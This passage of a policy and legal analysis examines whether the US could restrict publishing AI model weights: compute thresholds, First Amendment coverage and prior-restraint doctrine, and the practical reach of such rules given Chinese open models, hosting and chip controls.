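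Better training methods will make such cases more common, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models. The July FRONTIER bill had this weakness. It directed officials to consider efficiency gains when reviewing its threshold, but allowed them only to raise it.

The clause is too strict for the Ohio firm, which must wait 30 days to release a contract-reading tool. BIS could exempt small amounts of further training, as it did in Note 1 of the diffusion rule. This exemption would be safe for a version that merely lacks the original safeguards, because BIS has already tested the model without them. It would be less safe for a version trained on laboratory records about viruses, since a little specialised data might add an ability that the first test could not have found.

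The FRONTIER text leaves unclear whether the firm is a "frontier developer". Its definition of an advanced model counts the original training, but a frontier developer must itself have trained such a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the firm could reasonably argue that it had not.

The university group does not have to give notice under the clause. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI set a lower reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and the group's model is far below that too. It would fall below both thresholds even if it could design a new toxin.

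BIS could instead require notice of any model, however small, that has a listed dangerous ability. Every group that publishes a protein model would then have to find out whether its model had such an ability. Many could not run the tests safely, and the people who know what to test for may be unable to tell them, because some of that knowledge is classified. For a rule on small biological models to work, the government would probably have to do the testing, on a short list of model types, at no cost to the university.

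## Would requiring a licence to publish weights violate the First Amendment?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether model weights are speech. A developer that challenged the sample clause, or any other rule requiring permission to publish them, would probably bring the first such case.

A court would first decide whether the First Amendment applies to publishing weights at all, a question called *coverage*. If it doesn't apply, the government needs only a rational reason for its rule and would almost certainly win. If it does, the court must decide how strong a reason the government needs, and then whether a licensing system needs special safeguards. The government could still win at this stage, because it can lawfully restrict some speech.

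### Are weights speech?

Several groups told NTIA in 2024 that the First Amendment limits what the government may do about open models. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) made this claim outright, while the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) wrote more cautiously that officials may need to tailor their policies to the amendment. Replying to a joint comment from CDT, the software organisation Mozilla and others, Rozenshtein wrote that there is no general right to distribute weights.

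Rozenshtein argues that code is speech only when people use it much as they use other forms of communication. He prints the source code of a toy model beside its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer learns nothing from looking at the weights. To find out what they do, the engineer has to run the model or analyse it with other software.

Rozenshtein argues that weights do not become speech just because handing them over is the best way to inform people about them. He borrows this reasoning from the law professor Orin Kerr, who pointed out that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand someone the padlock. Everything communicates information about itself in this sense, so that standard would turn every object and act into speech.

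A better objection is that weights are scientific data, like seismograph readings, which are also hard to interpret by eye. Rozenshtein replies that people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe the world. This is true of most commercial releases but not of every model. The research group EleutherAI published its Pythia models with snapshots from throughout their training so that others could study how models learn, and researchers use those weights largely as data.

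Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. A developer might publish weights to protest AI regulation, in which case publishing them carries a message. And a restriction on weights might stop people from using a model to express themselves, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even though nobody reads the game's object code. He doubts the second exception will matter often, because most people use hosted models. That reasoning looks weaker after the June 2026 order to Anthropic, which cut off hosted access too.

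Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which Rozenshtein wrote with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, adds the Supreme Court's test for conduct such as flag burning. The person must intend to convey a particular message, and an audience must be likely to understand it. Weights seem to fail both parts, because a machine computes them and nobody can read them.

Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by comparing weights with object code. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms because engineers write and discuss them, whereas weights, like object code, are instructions to a machine. But the comparison doesn't settle the matter. Mark and Scher read the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein* opinion as denying protection to object code, but the panel expressed no opinion on it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001),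 a case about software for unlocking DVDs, the Second Circuit presumed that the First Amendment covers both object code and source code when one programmer uses it to communicate with another.

In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also argue that weights are mostly functional and that spreading them is conduct. They note that security researchers treat weights as valuable assets to be guarded against theft. This adds little to their argument, since an unpublished novel can also be worth stealing and is still speech.

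### The argument that language models are pure speech

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, draws almost the opposite distinction. An algorithm tells a computer what to do, so Paradis would let the government regulate it fairly freely. Weights are the data the algorithm works on, and a language model's weights represent an enormous collection of human writing. The developer chooses what goes into the collection and how much each part counts.

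The choice of training texts affects a model's answers; a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC's. The Supreme Court treated similar choices as expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies select and arrange users' posts. If the training texts are speech and selecting them is expression, Paradis sees no reason why the resulting model should have less protection.

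Paradis also doesn't think it matters that people can't read weights. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either, and the First Amendment protects music even when it states no idea.

The comparison with a disc is imperfect because a CD player plays the song that the musician recorded, whereas a model produces new text, much of which its developer never imagined and might reject. Paradis concedes that a model abstracts its material far more than a recording does, but finds nothing in the case law that makes this difference decisive. *NetChoice* is also an imperfect analogy for weights, because users of a social network see the posts that the company has selected, while someone who downloads a model sees none of the texts it was trained on.

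The argument is stronger when a developer deliberately gives a model a point of view. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) starts from *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court treated a designer's wedding websites as pure speech. It then discusses Anthropic's practice of writing a "constitution" of values and training its Claude models on it. A law that punished a developer for those values would be hard to defend under the First Amendment. A licensing rule for every model above a certain size would not target those values, but it would still delay the release of a model that expressed them.

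Paradis limits the argument to language models and assumes that a protein-folding model gets only the same protection as scientific data. On that view, the California company's language model from the earlier example would have more protection than the university's protein model.

### A test that depends on the release

The Third Circuit set out the most recent appellate test in February 2026, in the New Jersey gun-file case. It rejected the idea that the First Amendment covers all code, and held that judges must look at how people use the particular code and what, if anything, it communicates. The case did not involve AI, but the court's factors can be applied to weights:

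| Factor | A company's most advanced model | A small model released with a paper explaining how it works |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical nature** | Numbers that no person can read | Also numbers, but few enough to analyse in detail |
| **Use** | People run the model | Researchers take the model apart |
| **Sender and recipient** | Mostly developer to machine | Researcher to researcher |
| **Purpose** | To perform tasks | To support a scientific claim |
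| **Message** | Hard for the developer to identify | The finding described in the paper |

The company has a weak case under this test, but the researcher has a fairly good one. The Third Circuit also compared functional code with aeronautical charts. The Ninth Circuit had earlier likened such a chart to a compass, a product that people rely on, and contrasted it with a book about mushrooms, which is pure expression. A downloaded model is more like the chart than the book.

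The publisher has to supply the facts, which Defense Distributed failed to do even after the trial judge gave it a chance to add more. From the start, a developer would need evidence of who studies its weights and what they learn from them.

The Third Circuit's ruling binds federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands, and the Supreme Court may still replace its test. In September 2026 the Court told New Jersey to respond to the group's petition, but it may still decline to hear the case (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). Even if the Court held that the First Amendment covers all code that communicates, developers would still have to show that weights communicate something.

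For a large commercial release, the stronger argument is that the First Amendment does not cover publishing the weights, mainly because nobody receives an idea from the developer by reading the file. But a judge might not rule on that question. Judge Richey avoided it in Philip Karn's case by assuming that encryption code was speech and upholding the export control anyway.

### How strong a reason would the government need?

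If the First Amendment does cover weights, the answer depends on whether the rule is *content-based* or *content-neutral*. A content-based rule restricts speech because of its subject or viewpoint, while a content-neutral rule restricts it for some other reason, such as when, where or how it takes place. Mark and Scher give the example of public service announcements. A state ban on pictures of cannabis in them would be content-based, but a ban on all such announcements on local television after 10 p.m. would be content-neutral.

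Courts apply *strict scrutiny* to content-based rules, and few survive it. The government must have a compelling interest, and the rule must fit that interest closely, neither restricting much more speech than necessary nor leaving so much of the danger untouched that the stated purpose becomes hard to believe. Content-neutral rules face *intermediate scrutiny*, which they often survive. The government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the rule may not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires. The O'Brien test that Richey used is a version of intermediate scrutiny.

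The government would argue that it wants to control how weights function, not the ideas they express. The Lawfare essay makes this argument for SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor later vetoed. It would have required developers to rule out certain extremely dangerous capabilities or take precautions against their use. The essay compares the bill to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies, because the state's aim is to prevent fires.

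Courts have accepted similar arguments about ordinary code. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit upheld restrictions on the DVD software because it could unlock discs. Mark and Scher also cite a 2008 ruling that let the government prosecute an engineer for exporting nuclear simulation software, despite the defence that code is speech. In September 2026, a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology while xAI challenges it. The judge stressed the state's interest in protecting the public from sexualised images, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. That decision was preliminary and concerned a harmful use, so it is only weak evidence of how courts would treat publishing weights.

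The distinction between doing and saying works better for some dangers than for others. A model that breaks into a computer network does harm whether or not anyone reads its text, while a model that explains how to grow a virus is dangerous because a person understands the explanation. Officials would have to read the second model's answers and judge their subject matter to decide whether it needs a licence. Mark and Scher think a court might well call such a test content-based. The sample clause covers both kinds of danger, so a judge might treat its cyber test as content-neutral and its biological test as content-based.

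BIS could reply that it is only controlling a tool that would give the same help to anyone who asked, not censoring any answer. In a law review article, Salib supports part of this reply, arguing that a model's answers are not protected speech because no protected speaker is communicating through them. But Salib also says that rules on tools for speaking and listening must pass a lighter form of First Amendment review. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the answers as the speech of the person using the model. On either view, BIS would have to justify a rule that kept people from using a model to write or learn.

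The rule might survive strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban Americans from training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that the groups in the case were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think the government could cite this decision to defend a licence rule meant to stop models from helping people with biological weapons.

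That reading is probably too broad. The Court emphasised that the law covered support given to the groups or coordinated with them, and that it left people free to speak independently. Posting weights for the whole world is much closer to independent speech. In 1981 the Justice Department similarly distinguished technical help to a foreign firm from ordinary publication.

Under either level of scrutiny, BIS would have to show that its rule does some good, as the Sixth Circuit said in Peter Junger's case. This issue would be central in a case about weights. In June 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) complained that the order to Anthropic restricted two models but not others with similar hacking abilities. A developer could make the same complaint about a licence rule if users could already download an equally capable model from China. EFF accepts that the risks of advanced AI may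 justify limited regulation, but wants it to be rational and evenhanded.

A foreign developer working abroad could not easily bring such a case, because the First Amendment generally doesn't protect foreigners outside the country. American users and hosting companies could bring one. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without first asking the post office for it. If weights are speech, a ban on hosting Chinese models would therefore raise a First Amendment question.

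### Licensing as a prior restraint

Courts are more suspicious of a licence required before publication than of a penalty imposed afterwards, even when both cover the same weights. A licence requirement stops speech before anyone has shown that the speech is harmful, and an official may delay or refuse a licence for reasons that never become public.

Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. A *classic* prior restraint forbids a publication outright, usually by court order. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the case as allowing such a restraint only if publication threatens "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country.

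In 1979 a federal judge found enough danger to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter with similar information, so no appeals court ruled on it. The case gives the government some support for blocking a very dangerous release. It also suggests that such an order can quickly become pointless once somebody else publishes similar information.

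An *administrative* prior restraint makes people get a licence first. Courts may accept one if it has the right safeguards, most of which come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors, and Ronald Freedman showed one without doing so. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the system gave too little protection against wrongful censorship. It required three things:

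1. **A prompt decision.** Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either allow the film or go to court to stop it.
2. **Judicial review.** A court must be able to decide quickly whether the ban is lawful.
3. **The burden on the government.** The censor must prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film.

Mark and Scher add a fourth safeguard from later cases: officials must have clear standards for granting or refusing a licence. They also note that a content-neutral system doesn't need the full *Freedman* procedure. The Supreme Court ruled this way in 2002 on permits for large events in Chicago's parks, but it still required adequate standards and effective court review.

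The current export rules would do badly on these points. An "is-informed" letter takes effect immediately and may give few reasons, and ECRA bars most ordinary court review. A letter that BIS used to stop a release would have many of the faults that the *Bernstein* panel found in the encryption rules.

The sample clause does better, because it has a 30-day deadline and a stated standard. But once BIS had made its finding, the developer would need a licence that BIS might never grant, and would itself have to find a way to take the case to court. To satisfy *Freedman*, BIS would have to go to a judge promptly and prove that the model met the standard. Only Congress could set up such a procedure.

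Thirty days is probably short enough. In a 1971 case about imported photographs, the Supreme Court accepted a system that gave customs officials 14 days to go to court and the court 60 days to decide. On that timetable, a developer could wait about ten weeks. That would be tolerable for most releases, but a dispute over classified tests of a model's weapons knowledge might take much longer.

### Vagle's proposal

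In October 2026, Vagle proposed building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights are speech.

The case for including the safeguards is largely practical. If Congress includes them and courts later decide that weights are not speech, the government has lost some time and discretion. Without them, a ruling that weights are speech could invalidate the whole system, perhaps just as officials were trying to stop a dangerous release. The Justice Department gave Commerce a similar warning about its draft rule in 1981. Mark and Scher, who favour licensing and think weights probably lack protection, also advise lawmakers to draft as though courts will protect AI models strongly.

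Under these safeguards, an agency that must prove its case within weeks will sometimes lose because it has not finished testing, and the developer can then publish weights that nobody can recall. Congress could reduce this risk by having the deadline run only from the day the developer hands over a working copy of the model. It could also let a judge examine secret evidence in private.

*Freedman* governs how officials decide on a licence, but the government also needs a good enough reason to require one. A requirement that restricts the wrong models would fail even if it gave applicants a prompt hearing.

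### Papers, code and explanations

The First Amendment protects writing about AI much more securely than it protects weights. Rozenshtein expressly distinguishes weights from academic research and from the source code people write to build models. Mark and Scher think courts would treat a law classifying AI research as a classic prior restraint, so the government would need evidence of a danger close to the one in the *Progressive* case. They wrote in September 2025 that the government had no such evidence about AI. They think research inside a company might have somewhat less protection than university research, but would still have some.

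The First Amendment question affects how BIS could narrow the fundamental research exclusion in section 734.8. The safest exception to match the sample clause would cover only the finished weights of models above the threshold. The paper, training code, test results and any discussion of the work would stay outside the EAR, even if they came from the same project.

A broader exception for "advanced AI research" would be a serious mistake. It would require a licence for a conference talk on a training method, or for a class with foreign students in it. In 1981, the Justice Department thought courts would not tolerate licensing in similar situations. A broader exception would also give a challenger a much better case than one limited to weights, and a court that struck it down might strike down the restriction on weights too.

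The narrow version also helps BIS under intermediate scrutiny, where courts ask whether a rule leaves people other ways to communicate. A laboratory that has to wait before posting its weights can still publish everything it knows about the model. Critics would answer that nobody can fully check a claim about a model without the model itself. BIS could meet part of this objection by letting independent researchers have the weights during the waiting period.

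Research groups also share weights long before they publish them. If the exception made unfinished weights subject to the EAR, a university might need a licence before a foreign doctoral student could work on them. BIS could avoid this by applying the exception only to publication, so that weights would still count as research while they stayed within the group.

Some files will be hard to classify as either speech or tools. A paper might print a tiny model's weights to show how the model adds two numbers, and those weights plainly help explain an idea. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would never affect such a model. But a rule on small models with dangerous biological abilities might affect other hard cases, because a protein model's weights can be both the main result of a scientific study and a working tool.

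### Which rule is likeliest to survive?

The prospects of a rule depend on how a court answers the first two questions:

| Rule | If weights are not speech | If the rule is content-neutral | If the rule is content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice duty, with no power to stop publication** | Survives | Probably survives | Uncertain |
| **Licence above a compute threshold** | Survives | Could survive with standards, a deadline and court review | Probably fails without strong evidence about the particular model |
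| **Ban on named models** | Survives unless the government is punishing the developer | Needs strong evidence about each model | Fails unless the danger is grave and immediate |

A ban on named models is the riskiest of the three, partly because a developer can attack it without proving that weights are speech. In early 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin entered final judgment for Anthropic and set the label aside. She wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check" to retaliate against critics (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026, *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*).

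A judge ruled that the government violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for what the company said, whatever the legal status of its models. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) notes that the judge did not decide whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are themselves speech. The case is therefore not a ruling on weights, but it would help any developer that could show officials singled out its model for a similar reason.

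The June letter to Anthropic was open to this suspicion. It named two models, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes, and it came while the company was fighting the Defense Department. No court decided whether the order was retaliation, because Commerce withdrew it first. But naming a model is not always a sign of bad faith. If independent testers had found that one model gave unique help with a biological weapon, an order against that model would restrict less speech than a general rule. The government would do best to show a judge the test results and ask for the order.

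A licence requirement based on the number of operations used to train a model avoids the appearance of favouritism and is clearly content-neutral, because it does not depend on the model's output. But a threshold fits the danger imperfectly, since it can cover harmless models and miss dangerous small ones. Even under intermediate scrutiny, BIS might struggle to explain why the developer of a harmless model must ask permission.

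The sample clause improves the fit by requiring a finding of dangerous capability before BIS can demand a licence, but a court might call that requirement content-based. BIS would face some legal risk either way. The capability test is probably worth the risk because a rule that restricts only demonstrably dangerous models is easier to defend under both levels of scrutiny than one that restricts large models in general.

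A requirement only to give notice is the most likely to survive, because the developer remains free to publish. But it still forces the developer to speak, which can also raise a First Amendment problem. California requires AI developers to post a summary of their training data, and xAI sued to stop the law. In a preliminary ruling in March 2026, a federal judge found that the law probably does not violate the First Amendment (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). Three months later, Sokhansanj and Arnold warned in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026) that laws of this kind may still face First Amendment problems.

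A confidential notice to BIS should be easier to defend than California's law, because the developer would report a few facts to an agency and say nothing to the public. A 30-day wait before publication would make the notice more useful, but it would also be a short prior restraint. Courts would probably still uphold the requirement if the wait ended automatically and officials could extend it only by persuading a judge.

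## Would a narrower exclusion work in practice?

Even if a rule on open weights survived every court challenge, it could achieve little. BIS left open weights uncontrolled in January 2025 partly because it knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and thought the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. Both claims probably still hold in late 2026. But Chinese companies now publish the strongest open models, and a US rule on publishing would have little direct power over those companies.

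### Has an open model passed 10²⁶ operations?

Recent open models fall far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to the available estimates. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in January 2026. It estimates 4.2 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 4.9 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so all three are at roughly a twentieth of the threshold.

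The most likely exception is Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot posted on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes it as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion weights. However, the model consists largely of 896 "experts" and uses only 16 at a time. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* puts the active part at 104 billion weights for each piece of text.

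At six operations per active weight, training Kimi K3 took 6.24 × 10¹¹ operations for each piece of text. Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion pieces to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If it used 40 trillion, as in the earlier example of a frontier model, the total would be 2.5 × 10²⁵. Kimi K3 is therefore probably below the threshold too, though this calculation leaves out any later fine-tuning, which would also count.

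An American company could be the first to publish the weights of a model above the threshold. Elon Musk confirmed in February 2026 that xAI would publish Grok 3 (TechBriefly, 2026), which Epoch estimates is well over the threshold, but xAI does not seem to have released the weights. If it does, BIS's first claim will be false, but the release may add little because newer open models are probably at least as good. Even Grok 3's successor, Grok 4, scores 147.4 on Epoch's index of general ability, about equal to the open model Kimi K2.5 at 148.2, since their margins of error overlap.

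Epoch AI also estimates, speculatively, that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, about 86 times as many as Kimi K2.5. A licence threshold of 10²⁶ would cover Grok 4 but not an open model that matches it. Note 2 of the diffusion rule would not have corrected this, because matching an efficient open model takes few operations. BIS would have kept controlling Grok 4's weights even though anyone could download an equivalent.

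### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points. By May 2026, the average gap was four months and 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Two government bodies have tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. The institute treats the simulation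 result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and they include no active defenders.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar results. It rated GLM-5.2 equal to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking ability and to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has more recent measurements.

| Measurement | Ability | Gap |
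|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI, on GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, on GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |

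Measurements do not show a steady trend in the gap between open and closed models, although *Beyond the Binary* said in February 2026 that open models were rapidly closing it. Epoch's estimate of the gap in general capability grew by a month, while AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking ability shrank from the six to ten months it had found in 2025. AISI warned that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Every figure compares only released models, so it leaves out any that closed developers have finished but not released.

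The leading open model in all the hacking tests was Chinese. Moonshot ranks its own Kimi K3 behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5*. An American open-weight release could still change the order. Epoch scored Meta's closed Muse Spark at 155.1 in the spring, ahead of Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, and Meta has planned to publish the weights of a later version.

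### What would a delay achieve?

Nobody can recall published weights or stop users from removing the models' safeguards, so a rule has to apply before the upload, as the sample clause would. It is harder to say how much refusing a release at that stage would achieve.

Suppose BIS refuses a California company a licence to publish a model as good as the best closed ones. If the present gap holds, a Chinese company will publish a comparable model four to seven months later, so the refusal delays the spread of that capability by about half a year. There is no delay if the California company's model is only as good as Kimi K3.

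A gap of half a year can be useful. AISI describes it as time for defenders with the strongest closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without restrictions. One such weakness is the interval between when a software maker publishes a security fix in its code and when users receive the update. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A software maker that expects such attacks can shorten the interval, but it needs time to reorganise how it ships updates.

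Open models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both may be right. The hospital's slowness is a reason to delay releasing the most capable new model, but not to take away the older open models that defenders already use.

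### Can US rules reach foreign publishers?

The most obvious weakness of a narrower exclusion is that foreign laboratories would keep publishing weights. In theory, BIS could reach some of them by reviving the foreign direct product rule from the diffusion rule and extending it to published weights.

A narrower exclusion might cover many Chinese models. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot's disclosures point to export-grade Nvidia chips and chips from another, unnamed supplier. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, argues that Chinese developers build their open models by smuggling American-designed chips, renting foreign data centres and distilling American models (CNAS, 2026).

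BIS would first have to establish which chips a Chinese company had used to develop a particular model, which the company would have strong reason to hide. It would then need a company it could enforce the rule against. Z.ai, for example, would not seek US permission to post a file in Beijing. The rule would mainly affect companies with business in the United States, such as an American website that supplies copies to users abroad.

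An export rule also wouldn't stop people in the United States from getting foreign models, because downloading a Chinese model to a computer in Ohio is not an export. The rule might stop an American website from serving the model to a user in Kenya while an American criminal used the same file freely. Keeping a foreign model out of the United States would require an import or hosting rule.

### Beijing's draft controls

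The objection also assumes that China will let its companies keep publishing. According to CNAS (2026), China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, including a possible ban on public release. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) predicted a tiered system in which companies could release basic models freely, advanced models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China.

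On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies could still offer foreigners hosted access, but the controls would cover deploying a model abroad if it contained restricted technology. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that the draft would ban exports of tools for generating malicious code.

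Like the US publication exclusion, the draft exempts what is already public. It seems to differ on the first release, which the EAR leave to the developer. Exporters had to begin registering certain transfers before the rules were final, and the public could comment until 15 November.

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published later that month, described the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open models and discussed the implications for AI sovereignty. A ministry in Nairobi that already runs GLM-5.3 could keep using it, but would depend on Beijing for the next version.

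So far, China has allowed open releases. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same account assured companies they could carry on selling "as usual". The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as showing that Beijing could stop the flow of models abroad if it chose.

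If China also restricted the release of comparable weights, a US refusal to allow publication would no longer lose its effect after half a year, because no Chinese substitute would follow. That would strengthen the case for a narrower exclusion, but each refusal would also do more harm to users abroad, who would have nothing equivalent to download. The US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September, so they could in principle discuss release rules, but there is no sign that they have agreed on any.

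### Khawam's chokepoints

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning stages where many people depend on a few suppliers. Making and running large models are chokepoints because both require scarce hardware, but copying published weights is not, since anyone who has them can supply everyone else.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research group that favours strict controls, lists chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and know-how about models. Closing off the right ones raises China's costs and lengthens its timelines, according to FDD (2025). Of the four, only know-how about models involves anything a developer could publish.

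There is evidence that hardware controls hurt Chinese developers. Cheung and Wang report that leading Chinese founders think their shortage of computing power leaves the country roughly two years behind. Yet the measured gap between Chinese open models and American closed ones is four to seven months. Chinese developers have made up much of the difference with better methods. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company could not simply add computing power, so it concentrated on research and efficiency, according to Fortune (2026). Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that they did not stop DeepSeek from producing highly competitive models.

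Just Security takes a middle position, holding that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose real costs and delays but can no longer determine who leads in AI. The founders' estimate fits that view, but it is a weak measurement because Chinese founders may overstate the shortage to win state support, and nobody can observe how good their models would be with unlimited chips.

Hardware controls may even have encouraged open release. Cheung and Wang think China deliberately supports open weights in response to its lack of computing power, partly because open models give Chinese chipmakers something to design for. They also think China is taking advantage of the fact that the US has no legal tools against published weights. If they are right, tightening chip controls without restricting publication could make Chinese models weaker but lead to more of them being released openly.

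### The November 2026 rule

BIS's rule on remote computing is the clearest case of a control that applies before a model exists. BIS (2026) explained that the rule is meant to stop companies from evading the limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in third countries.

Suppose a Beijing laboratory wants to train its next open model in a Malaysian data centre. The exporter may need a licence to ship the chips, and the data centre needs one to provide the laboratory with computing power on a large scale. BIS decides the data centre's applications case by case. If BIS refuses, the laboratory has to train a smaller model, wait, or use Chinese chips. The rule doesn't depend on whether the weights will be public, so it works without any change to section 734.7 and avoids most of the free speech problem.

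Much depends on whether data centres can identify their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including indirect owners, because a Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary in another country. It has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter chip licensing. The rule is weeks old, so it is too early to know how well it works.

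Even perfect enforcement would not restrict finished models. If the Beijing laboratory publishes its weights, a German hosting company can run them in the same Malaysian data centre for its own customers, because the remote-computing requirement depends on where the company using the computing power has its headquarters. A hardware rule also does not stop an American developer from training a model legally at home and then posting the weights, which could be controlled only at the point of upload.

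### Hosts and cloud companies

Officials cannot monitor everyone who downloads a file, but most users of a very large model never download it. Kimi K3 has almost four times as many weights as GLM-5.2, and few people own computers that could run it, so most users pay a company to run it for them. OpenRouter offered Kimi K3 from seven providers on the day the weights came out, according to Willison (2026).

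Moonshot's licence requires any company that sells hosted models and has group revenue above $20 million over 12 months to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use. If Moonshot can expect to find and bill these companies, a regulator with subpoenas can find them too. MacCarthy proposes a rule that would make hosts stop offering a model after it fails a federal review. That rule would be practical to enforce against large American hosts.

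A hosting rule would leave the most dangerous users largely unaffected, because a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group can run the model on its own machines. The hardware needed for a given level of ability is also getting easier to buy. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. The rule would therefore become less effective at controlling any given capability as smaller models acquired it.

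R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting access to one provider controls a capability or only who can use it easily. Hosting rules mostly control who can use it easily. This would probably reduce misuse by amateurs, since many criminals look for the easiest tool, but change little about what states can do.

The rule would also affect ordinary businesses. The coding company Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its own agent, Fortune reports, and the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for routine work. Some of these companies could run the weights themselves, but they would have to buy or rent the machines. Others would return to more expensive closed models.

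### Would users abroad switch to Chinese models?

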